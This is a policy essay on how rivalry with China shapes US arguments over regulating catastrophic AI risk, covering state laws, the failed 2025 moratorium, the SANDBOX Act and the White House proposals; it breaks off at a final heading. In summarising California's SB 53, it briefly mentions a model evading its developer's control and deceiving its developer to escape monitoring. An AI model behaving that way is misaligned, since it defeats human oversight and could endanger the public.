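# How competition with China shapes US arguments for and against regulating catastrophic AI risk

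## The three arguments and how they meet in Congress

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. Members of Congress have proposed several since 2025, and they argue about them on three grounds: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether rules would help China overtake the United States, and whether the government may tell AI companies what to publish or what their systems may produce. Opponents of regulation cite competition with China as a reason to leave American companies alone, while some supporters cite it as a reason to test and guard American models.

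### What lawmakers mean by catastrophic risk

Each bill sets its own threshold for catastrophic risk, but California's SB 53, which is already in force, gives a fair idea of the scale. It covers the foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, which SB 53 defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

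The incident must also involve a model doing one of four things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight; doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased decisions, lost jobs or a model's repetition of information that anyone could find elsewhere, and it explicitly excludes a fall in share prices. Some people in the debate fear far worse than 50 deaths, up to human extinction, but a legislator can vote for a threshold like California's without sharing that fear.

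President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy or public health and safety to share their safety test results with the government before release. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to Reuters's *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). The repeal immediately halted the testing and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Biden's order had also led to the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that wrote voluntary guidelines. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it now evaluates AI models.

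States then wrote their own rules, and companies facing the prospect of many different ones asked Congress for a single national rule. New AI capabilities added to the pressure. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that 32 House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director in May 2026 about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws faster than companies and governments can patch them. The members wanted more defenders to have access to such models. They also wrote that federal agencies need to notice major new capabilities in any field as they emerge and "respond quickly."

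### The race argument

The race argument is that rules on American AI developers would let China overtake the United States, and that this would be worse than the risk the rules address. It rests on four premises, which its supporters seldom state together.

1. Whoever leads in AI gains a lasting advantage. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's AI strategy, officials write that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for the technology and gain "broad economic and military benefits." They compare the contest to the space race.

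2. Rules slow American developers. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, made this case to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025). He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills across the country and argued that the cost of complying with conflicting rules falls hardest on small firms. To let such a patchwork develop at the start of a race with China, he said, would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot."

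3. China would not slow down. An American safety law does not bind a Chinese laboratory developing its models in China, so restraint in the United States would be one-sided. President Trump, in the statement that opens the Action Plan, describes global competitors who already "race to exploit these technologies."

4. Losing the lead is worse than the risk. Authoritarian governments use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and a country that depends on their technology gives them a hold over its information systems. A United States that had fallen behind would still face the dangers of powerful AI, now in systems that a rival government controls. It would also have less to bargain with: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026, according to Axios, that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the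 United States held the lead.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and each is disputed. For example, someone who wants the United States to stay ahead but thinks an incident report costs a large company almost nothing has no reason under this argument to oppose incident reports. Someone can also accept the argument and still believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, because the argument is about which danger is greater.

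The argument was familiar well before 2025, but it became federal policy in the first half of that year. On the day of Trump's inauguration the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on reasoning tasks and that anyone could download and run. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The timing helped supporters of deregulation. The Washington Times (2025) mentioned a Chinese firm's new gains in its report on the repeal of Biden's order, and quoted a former intelligence official, Bob Gourley, who welcomed the repeal because most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster." DeepSeek also raised security concerns, and by February members of Congress were moving to limit use of its product, as the Associated Press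 reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

Three days after his inauguration, Trump signed an order to replace Biden's. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) begins with the country's leadership in AI and the need to maintain it. The order sets a US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance (quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*) and gives officials 180 days to write a plan.

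Vice President JD Vance took the message to an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also argued, in a point that has little to do with China, that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Without naming a country in that passage, he said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries, and that the administration would block such efforts.

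The Action Plan followed on July 23. It repeats the race argument in the first lines of its introduction and applies it to domestic law, saying that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape." It also presents the repeal of Biden's order as a first step toward winning the race.

### The security argument and the free speech objection

Vance's warning about theft is part of a second argument, that rivalry with China is a reason to regulate. This argument also has four premises.

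1. The most capable models can do grave harm, and American models will be able to do it first. The Action Plan's authors accept this. In the chapter on security, which is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), they write that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because the United States leads, they expect the risks in its models to be a preview of what adversaries will have next.

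2. Rivals can get hold of American models, or of the means to build their equal. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product without the expense of making it. Anthropic used the prospect of Chinese theft of intellectual property to argue for better protection and for stricter export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad, Axios reported in May 2026.

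3. Developers will not test and guard their models well enough unless the law makes them. California's legislature gave a mild version of this in its findings for SB 53: the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

4. An untested or badly guarded model would cost the United States more than the rules would. If China can steal the leading model, American spending pays for Chinese progress, and if a developer loses control of a model, being ahead of China does not help the people it harms.

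A politician can accept both arguments at once. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to administration officials in May 2026 of a "dual mandate" to win the race against China while dealing with critical security challenges on the way. The Action Plan is also meant to meet both demands. It calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" the developers and for tighter enforcement of export controls on chips, but it does not propose requiring developers to submit to the evaluations. So the two camps largely agree about the danger from AI and the rivalry with China, but they disagree about whether companies will take enough care without a legal duty and what drawbacks such a duty would have.

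The free speech objection is that laws that require companies to publicly describe their products' dangers, or that regulate what their models may tell users, can compel or restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. Those who raise it also fear that officials would use their power over AI safety to suppress opinions they dislike.

### State laws and preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress may also bar the states from regulating a subject at all, whether or not it sets a federal rule in place of theirs. A president cannot do this by decree, so the Action Plan relies on funding. It tells federal agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related funds, but adds that the federal government should not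 interfere with "prudent" state laws. Trump was blunter in the speech announcing the plan, calling for one federal standard "that supersedes all states," as Thierer reminded the subcommittee.

The dispute over preemption has mostly been about two state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one of them, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and how they secure their model weights. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of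 any part outside evaluators played in them. They must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use only internally.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a theft of model weights or a loss of control that leads to injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and significantly raises the catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

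SB 53 is a disclosure law, so the free speech objection is relevant to it. It does not let California stop a release or set how safe a model must be. The law does not mention China, although developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect national security.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble the California law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. The two states now have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The laws differ in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident and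 lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Thierer, who testified eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, wanted Congress to preempt this kind of law. Besides citing compliance costs, he argued that one or two large states can in practice set the rule for everyone because developers sell to the whole country, and that state officials lack the classified intelligence that may matter to AI safety. Preemption can leave developers without rules, but he would have CAISI and its parent agency oversee frontier models, with more money and authority from Congress, and he left room for federal transparency requirements.

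In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom defended SB 53 by pointing to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. The drafters expected one to follow. The law gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and California may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rule by meeting an equally strict federal one. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025. The largest companies have meanwhile become less worried about state regulation. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a similar bill in Illinois. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that if enough big states passed matching laws, they would in effect create a national standard.

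### Why a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes

A bill needs a simple majority to pass either the House or the Senate, but senators can debate most bills without limit unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Forty-one senators can block a bill that the other 59 support, a tactic called the filibuster. Republicans began 2025 with 53 Senate seats, so even when united they needed seven votes from outside the party to end debate.

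Lawmakers have ways around this, but none are easy. They can pass budget bills by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the provisions must bear directly on federal spending or revenue. They can also attach a measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes every year. That bill still needs 60 votes, but few members want to be seen voting against it.

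Senators persuaded by the race argument want state AI laws blocked, while those most worried about catastrophe won't give up these laws without getting something in return. Neither group has had the 60 votes the rule requires, so a lasting federal law needs support from both. They were still far from agreement in late September 2026. With the Senate in its last week before the midterm elections, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

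## The attempt to suspend state AI laws in 2025

Republican leaders first tried to block state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The bill went through reconciliation, so the party needed no Democratic votes to pass it. The version the House passed in May contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December.

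### What the moratorium covered

The moratorium was in section 43201(c) of the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, just after a provision giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize computer systems with commercial AI. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The definitions were broad. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran even partly on AI, and ordinary statistical software could count as an automated decision system if its scores materially influenced human decisions.

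The moratorium would still have let states enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties. It also exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, as long as they added no substantive requirements on matters such as design, documentation or liability. Requirements from general laws were allowed if they treated AI like other software that does a comparable job. But that allowance was part of the exemption for laws that make AI easier to deploy, so a court reading the text literally might have denied it to an ordinary consumer protection law. The National Conference of State Legislatures feared the moratorium would even reach permits for data centers, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*.

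The provision would have affected catastrophic risk by suspending state laws, though it did not mention catastrophic risk, China or speech. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills at the time. Both rely on civil penalties, so the states probably could not have enforced the main requirements of either until 2035.

Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried to strike the moratorium from the budget bill and lost, 29 to 24. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

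### Broadband money and the five-year compromise

A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws did not fit the Senate's Byrd rule, which limits what a budget bill may contain. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition on federal money. His first version would have shut states that regulate AI out of a $42 billion program for building broadband networks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A revised version applied the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and called the moratorium a "temporary pause," as Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this approach.

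Cruz said that only the $500 million was at stake. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee replied that the conditions applied to money awarded under "this section," which in the broadband statute means the whole $42.45 billion program. Under Cruz's reading, California could have kept its AI laws by giving up its share of a fairly small fund, so the provision would have put strong pressure on the large states he complained about only if the Democrats were right.

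Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned instead about losing her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It also let states regulate matters such as children's online safety and the use of a person's likeness, provided their laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

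Critics thought the proviso would cancel the exemptions. A law against AI imitations of singers falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find that it burdens AI disproportionately. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee published a collection of objections, in which one group concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect "would not be protected." The compromise also had no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

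Blackburn abandoned the deal the next evening. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium and the $500 million. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment.

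Opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), he said on the floor that a few hours earlier the compromise "would have passed easily." He may have been right that it would have passed, but the margin would have been thin, because four Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it.

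### The China argument on both sides

Cruz and his allies relied heavily on the race argument. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Cruz said before the vote that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China." Industry groups made the same case more soberly in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Consumer Technology Association called the moratorium essential to American leadership in AI, and the Information Technology Industry Council warned that the country could not take its lead for granted. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made the same point as Thierer about compliance costs for small firms.

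Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made a stronger version of this argument after the vote. He told StateScoop that China and other countries were pursuing "coordinated national strategies to dominate AI," while the United States was holding its companies back with conflicting state rules. By this reasoning, a country can lose time through disorganization even if no single rule is unreasonable. But Castro and the industry groups did not estimate how much state laws would delay a frontier developer.

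Many Republicans who opposed the moratorium accepted that the country was in a race with China. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans' Big Beautiful Bill* records that Cantwell read part of their letter on the floor. The governors agreed that AI would dominate industrial competition with China, and noted that states had already barred Chinese-affiliated companies from buying farmland and property near military bases. But they wrote that "America should not sacrifice the health and safety and prosperity of its people" to win.

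Cantwell also argued that the moratorium would help Chinese companies by stopping states from acting against AI developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The House text supports her argument, since it protected any AI model in interstate commerce, regardless of the developer's country. A state law restricting DeepSeek's model would have been as vulnerable as one restricting OpenAI's. Supporters could answer that defending the country against foreign companies is a federal job, but the provision gave no federal agency new powers to do it.

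Republican populists cared more about the power of American technology companies. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast to denounce an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists," according to AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Many conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their opinions during the pandemic and around elections, and saw no reason to exempt the same industry from state law.

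Cruz tried to use that resentment to defend the moratorium. *Ted Cruz Fears GOP Senator's Attempt to Scrap Provision in Trump's Megabill* (The Daily BS, 2025) quotes him as saying that a vote to remove it was a vote for the "DEI speech police" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). His remark caricatured a serious argument that if a state holds developers liable when their systems discriminate, they may try to avoid lawsuits by changing what their models tell users. Blackburn drew the opposite conclusion about speech, since she listed conservatives among the people the companies would exploit.

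### Leaving catastrophic risk without a rule

Biden's testing requirements were gone and no federal law had replaced them, so a moratorium on state laws would have left frontier developers with no legal duties aimed specifically at catastrophic risk. Greene raised a similar objection in a post on X quoted by AP. She argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so stopping the states from acting was potentially dangerous.

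Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in a New York Times essay on June 5, 2025. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so ten years was far too long to stop states from acting. Without a federal plan, he wrote, a moratorium would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. He proposed a federal standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models for national security risks and how they reduce those risks. He accepted that the standard could override state laws once it was in place.

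Supporters replied that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a federal law. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the moratorium a compromise that put "getting regulation right over getting it fast." He and several trade groups wanted consistent national rules eventually.

This reply is weak because the moratorium would have removed the main pressure on Congress to act. The prospect of state laws gives companies a reason to accept a federal rule that they could otherwise simply oppose. A deadline might have solved the problem, for example by letting state laws resume if Congress had passed nothing after a year, but the House text had only the ten-year limit.

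Catastrophic risk was a minor theme in the campaign against the moratorium, and the people most worried about it benefited from a coalition that had formed largely for other reasons. State officials talked mostly about fraud, deepfakes, children and biased decisions. In *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a floor speech in the Congressional Record, a Democratic senator cited letters of protest from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, and from 40 state attorneys general. He also warned about weight-loss advertisements aimed at teenage girls and algorithms that deny medical care.

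### How much state laws burden frontier developers

Thierer's figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills, which also appears in Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), counts bills under consideration. Most bills never become law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). These ranged from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars, and many had little to do with frontier model development.

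*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the best breakdown of state AI laws, using figures from New York University's Center on Tech Policy. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and 15 created programs to fund research.

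Fu and Phillips-Robins found only one law that placed significant requirements on AI development, Colorado's AI Act. It covers systems used for important decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care, and requires developers to document these systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law to June 2026. California also passed narrower requirements in 2024, including one that developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. Even counting these, only a few percent of the year's laws placed any requirements on developers, and none addressed catastrophic risk.

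SB 53 and the RAISE Act changed this. But the two laws now largely match, so a company can write one safety framework for both states. It should have little trouble complying with either law if it always uses the shorter deadline for reporting an incident. The laws also place little burden on small startups, which are exempt from the strictest requirements.

The number of laws is an imperfect measure of burden, however. One demanding law in California could cost a developer more than a hundred laws on deepfakes would, and companies also spend money tracking bills that never pass. State laws could also have conflicted. New York's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of deadly or very costly incidents. If several states had adopted this rule but interpreted it differently, a developer might have been free to release a model in Texas but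 not in New York.

In 2025, the burden from state laws on frontier developers was mainly a prediction. That is a reason to watch what states do, and perhaps to write a federal rule before their laws diverge, but it only weakly supports the claim that state laws were already causing the United States to lose its lead over China. Fu and Phillips-Robins reached a similar view. They thought that preempting all state AI law was probably unnecessary, but that the case for federal regulation was strongest for the development of advanced models, because developers sell to a national market and national security expertise is mostly in Washington.

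### Earlier preemption usually came with a federal rule

Congress has often overridden state laws on new technologies, usually by replacing them with federal rules. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, after a series of fatal collisions, to run a national system of airspace rules. In the 1960s California began to limit car emissions, and other states prepared to follow. Manufacturers, who had opposed regulation, then asked for a national standard. Congress authorized one in 1965 and preempted state rules in 1967, but let California seek permission to keep its own. Car companies found two standards manageable.

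The closest precedent for the fear that one state will regulate the whole country is a Vermont law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a bill replacing it with a much weaker federal rule. This is encouraging for opponents of state AI laws, because Congress acted quickly once a state imposed a rule that a national industry could not accept. But it is also a reason to doubt that Congress needed to suspend nearly all state AI laws in advance.

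One exception came in 1978, when Congress deregulated airlines and barred states from setting fares or routes, although federal safety rules remained. Another, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, is probably the best precedent for the AI moratorium, since it suspended new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal one. But it dealt with only a few kinds of tax and at first lasted three years. In Bracy's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, Omer Tene, a partner at Goodwin, said that federal moratoriums had typically covered specific technologies that the federal government already regulated, while the AI moratorium applied to a very broad technology "absent any semblance of federal regulation."

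The lack of a federal rule also raised a constitutional question. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate, and that a federal law preempting state law must regulate private actors. Fu and Phillips-Robins read this to mean that Congress must create a federal scheme for the same subject. Defenders of the moratorium could cite the same decision, which treated the 1978 airline law as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. Congress could try to give AI developers a similar right, but the House wrote its text as an order to the states.

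Replacing state AI laws with a federal rule could slow innovation. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration slow new technology more than safety requires, and a single federal AI regulator could burden companies more than fifty sets of state rules would.

### The defense bill

The campaign for preemption continued after its defeat in July. At a Senate hearing in September, Cruz again told colleagues that "America is in an AI race against China," in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The Center for American Progress (2025) noted that preemption was still a top priority for the industry and the administration by November.

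That month Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Trump endorsed the idea on social media on November 18. He called for one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes, in the NDAA or a separate bill, and warned that otherwise China would easily catch up in AI. He also complained that states were trying to build "woke" ideology into AI models, combining the arguments about Chinese competition and speech as Cruz had done in the summer.

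Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans now had to win over Democrats but had little to offer them. Trump spoke of a federal standard, but House leaders published no text showing what it would require of frontier developers. Democrats who wanted safety rules were being asked to give up state laws without knowing what would replace them.

Republicans were still divided too. Governors Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the plan, as did Greene and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress against it. The defense bill's importance also worked against preemption, because its managers had good reason to leave out anything that might lose them votes. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the bill was not the best place for the measure and said Republicans would look for another. The final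 text, released five days later, omitted the measure, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

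## The White House framework, the SANDBOX Act and free speech

Trump's order of December 11 was one of four Republican proposals for what should follow the failed moratorium. Ted Cruz had published a framework and a first bill in September 2025. Marsha Blackburn released a draft law of nearly 300 pages on March 18, 2026, and the White House sent Congress its own recommendations two days later. The moratorium's text had not mentioned speech, but all four proposals gave free speech as a reason for federal action. The complaints behind them differed, however, and some of their remedies would themselves regulate speech.

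### Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

Cruz presented his framework on September 10 at a hearing on the Action Plan. Its five parts cover innovation, free speech, conflicting state and foreign rules, AI scams, and human dignity. The SANDBOX Act, which he introduced the same day, deals only with innovation. It would create a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test products without following certain rules. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, and more than fifty countries now have them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

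The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, describes how a company would get a waiver. The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), names the federal rule it wants waived or changed, and explains why its product's benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. OSTP has 14 days to pass the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency then has 90 days to decide, and can ask for 30 more. If the agency misses the deadline, OSTP presumes it has no objection. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who can overrule the agency.

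A waiver lasts two years, and a company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement with the government and cannot fix the breach. Companies must report any harm to consumers within 72 hours, and consumers keep their right to sue.

The director could also propose waivers that any company could use. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) points out that if an agency rejected one, OSTP could appeal and then decide its own appeal. Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend. Congress could approve the list by simple majorities, so 41 senators could not block it.

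The sandbox covers agency rules, but not statutes or state laws. Kraus's examples of rules that companies might want waived include transportation rules that assume a human driver and the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Roll Call, in *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025), that companies with unsafe products could get "hall passes." Cruz responded to such criticism at the hearing by saying that the sandbox was not a free pass and that conduct that is illegal without AI would stay illegal with it.

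The bill would have little immediate effect on catastrophic risk, because there is no federal rule on frontier models to waive. But it covers even rules that Congress has expressly ordered an agency to write. If Congress later told the Commerce Department to write testing rules for frontier models, a developer could apply for an exemption from them. The agency would have to consider the danger to human life, but OSTP would make the final decision. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing the testing requirements into the statute.

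Cruz defended the bill mainly with the race argument. If China wins, he said, "the world risks an order built on surveillance and coercion." Yet the waiver provisions do not mention China, and they appear to let an American subsidiary of a Chinese company apply. Excusing a bank from explaining its credit decisions also seems unlikely to help the United States build better frontier models. Kraus accepts that deregulation can speed up AI development, but notes that some policies for competing with China add rules, such as a proposed requirement for location tracking in advanced chips.

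The free speech part of the framework aims to stop government censorship, overhaul the AI goals of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the agency that houses CAISI), and resist foreign governments that try to censor Americans. Cruz is especially concerned about jawboning, in which officials press a private company to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said at a later hearing that the Biden administration had done this to social media companies, and warned that officials could use the same methods to distort what Americans learn from AI. He promised a separate bill on jawboning.

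The framework promises federal standards that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, told the September hearing that differing state laws give more power to the largest companies, because only they can afford to comply. Cruz did not say at the hearing what a federal standard would contain.

### The December 2025 executive order

Since Trump could not preempt state laws on his own, he told federal agencies to pressure the states. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to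 other grants.

The order opens with the race argument, although it does not name China. Trump writes that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He adds that state laws increasingly make companies build ideological bias into their models. He cites Colorado's AI Act, which he says may force a model to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

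The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump named no disclosure law, but SB 53 is an obvious candidate.

However, the order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The First Amendment applies to the federal government as well as to California, so if California's requirement to publish a safety framework is unconstitutional compelled speech, the same federal requirement would be too. Officials who want the federal standard can still object that a state law requires too much, or that companies should have only one set of reporting rules to follow, but those objections are about the burden on companies, not free speech.

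The order tells Trump's advisers to write a proposal for Congress that would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. It does not list frontier safety laws among these exceptions, and it does not mention catastrophic risk.

### The White House framework of March 2026

The advisers' proposal, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes a short set of recommendations in seven parts. The recommendation that matters most to frontier developers is to bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

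States also could not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This matters for catastrophic risk because many of the feared disasters involve a criminal or terrorist misusing a model. A court might still let a state punish a developer for its own carelessness, such as skipping an obvious test, but the developer would have a strong defense.

In place of the state laws, the White House recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and make plans to "mitigate potential concerns," in consultation with developers. It does not recommend requiring developers to run tests, report incidents or answer the agencies' questions, and it advises Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. This approach would leave the public dependent on voluntary cooperation, as the moratorium would have done, though one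 can argue in its defense that developers already cooperate with CAISI and that a rule written in 2026 could soon be out of date. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that considers the framework a solid basis for negotiation, calls it incomplete on transparency.

The framework does not name China either. It refers to "national competitiveness" and a strategy for global AI dominance. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, which supports the framework, makes the connection to China explicit by presenting preemption as part of an "AI Cold War" with the country.

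The part on speech recommends that Congress stop the federal government from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas." It also recommends that Congress give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information the platform provides. These recommendations would restrain only federal officials, and neither mentions safety disclosures.

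By June the White House was willing to set aside some of this concern about speech to block state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was negotiating to preempt those laws in return for three federal measures. The Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms take reasonable care to protect minors, the NO FAKES Act would create liability for unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, and the third measure was a federal age verification rule. Free speech groups objected to the deal.

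### Blackburn's duty of care

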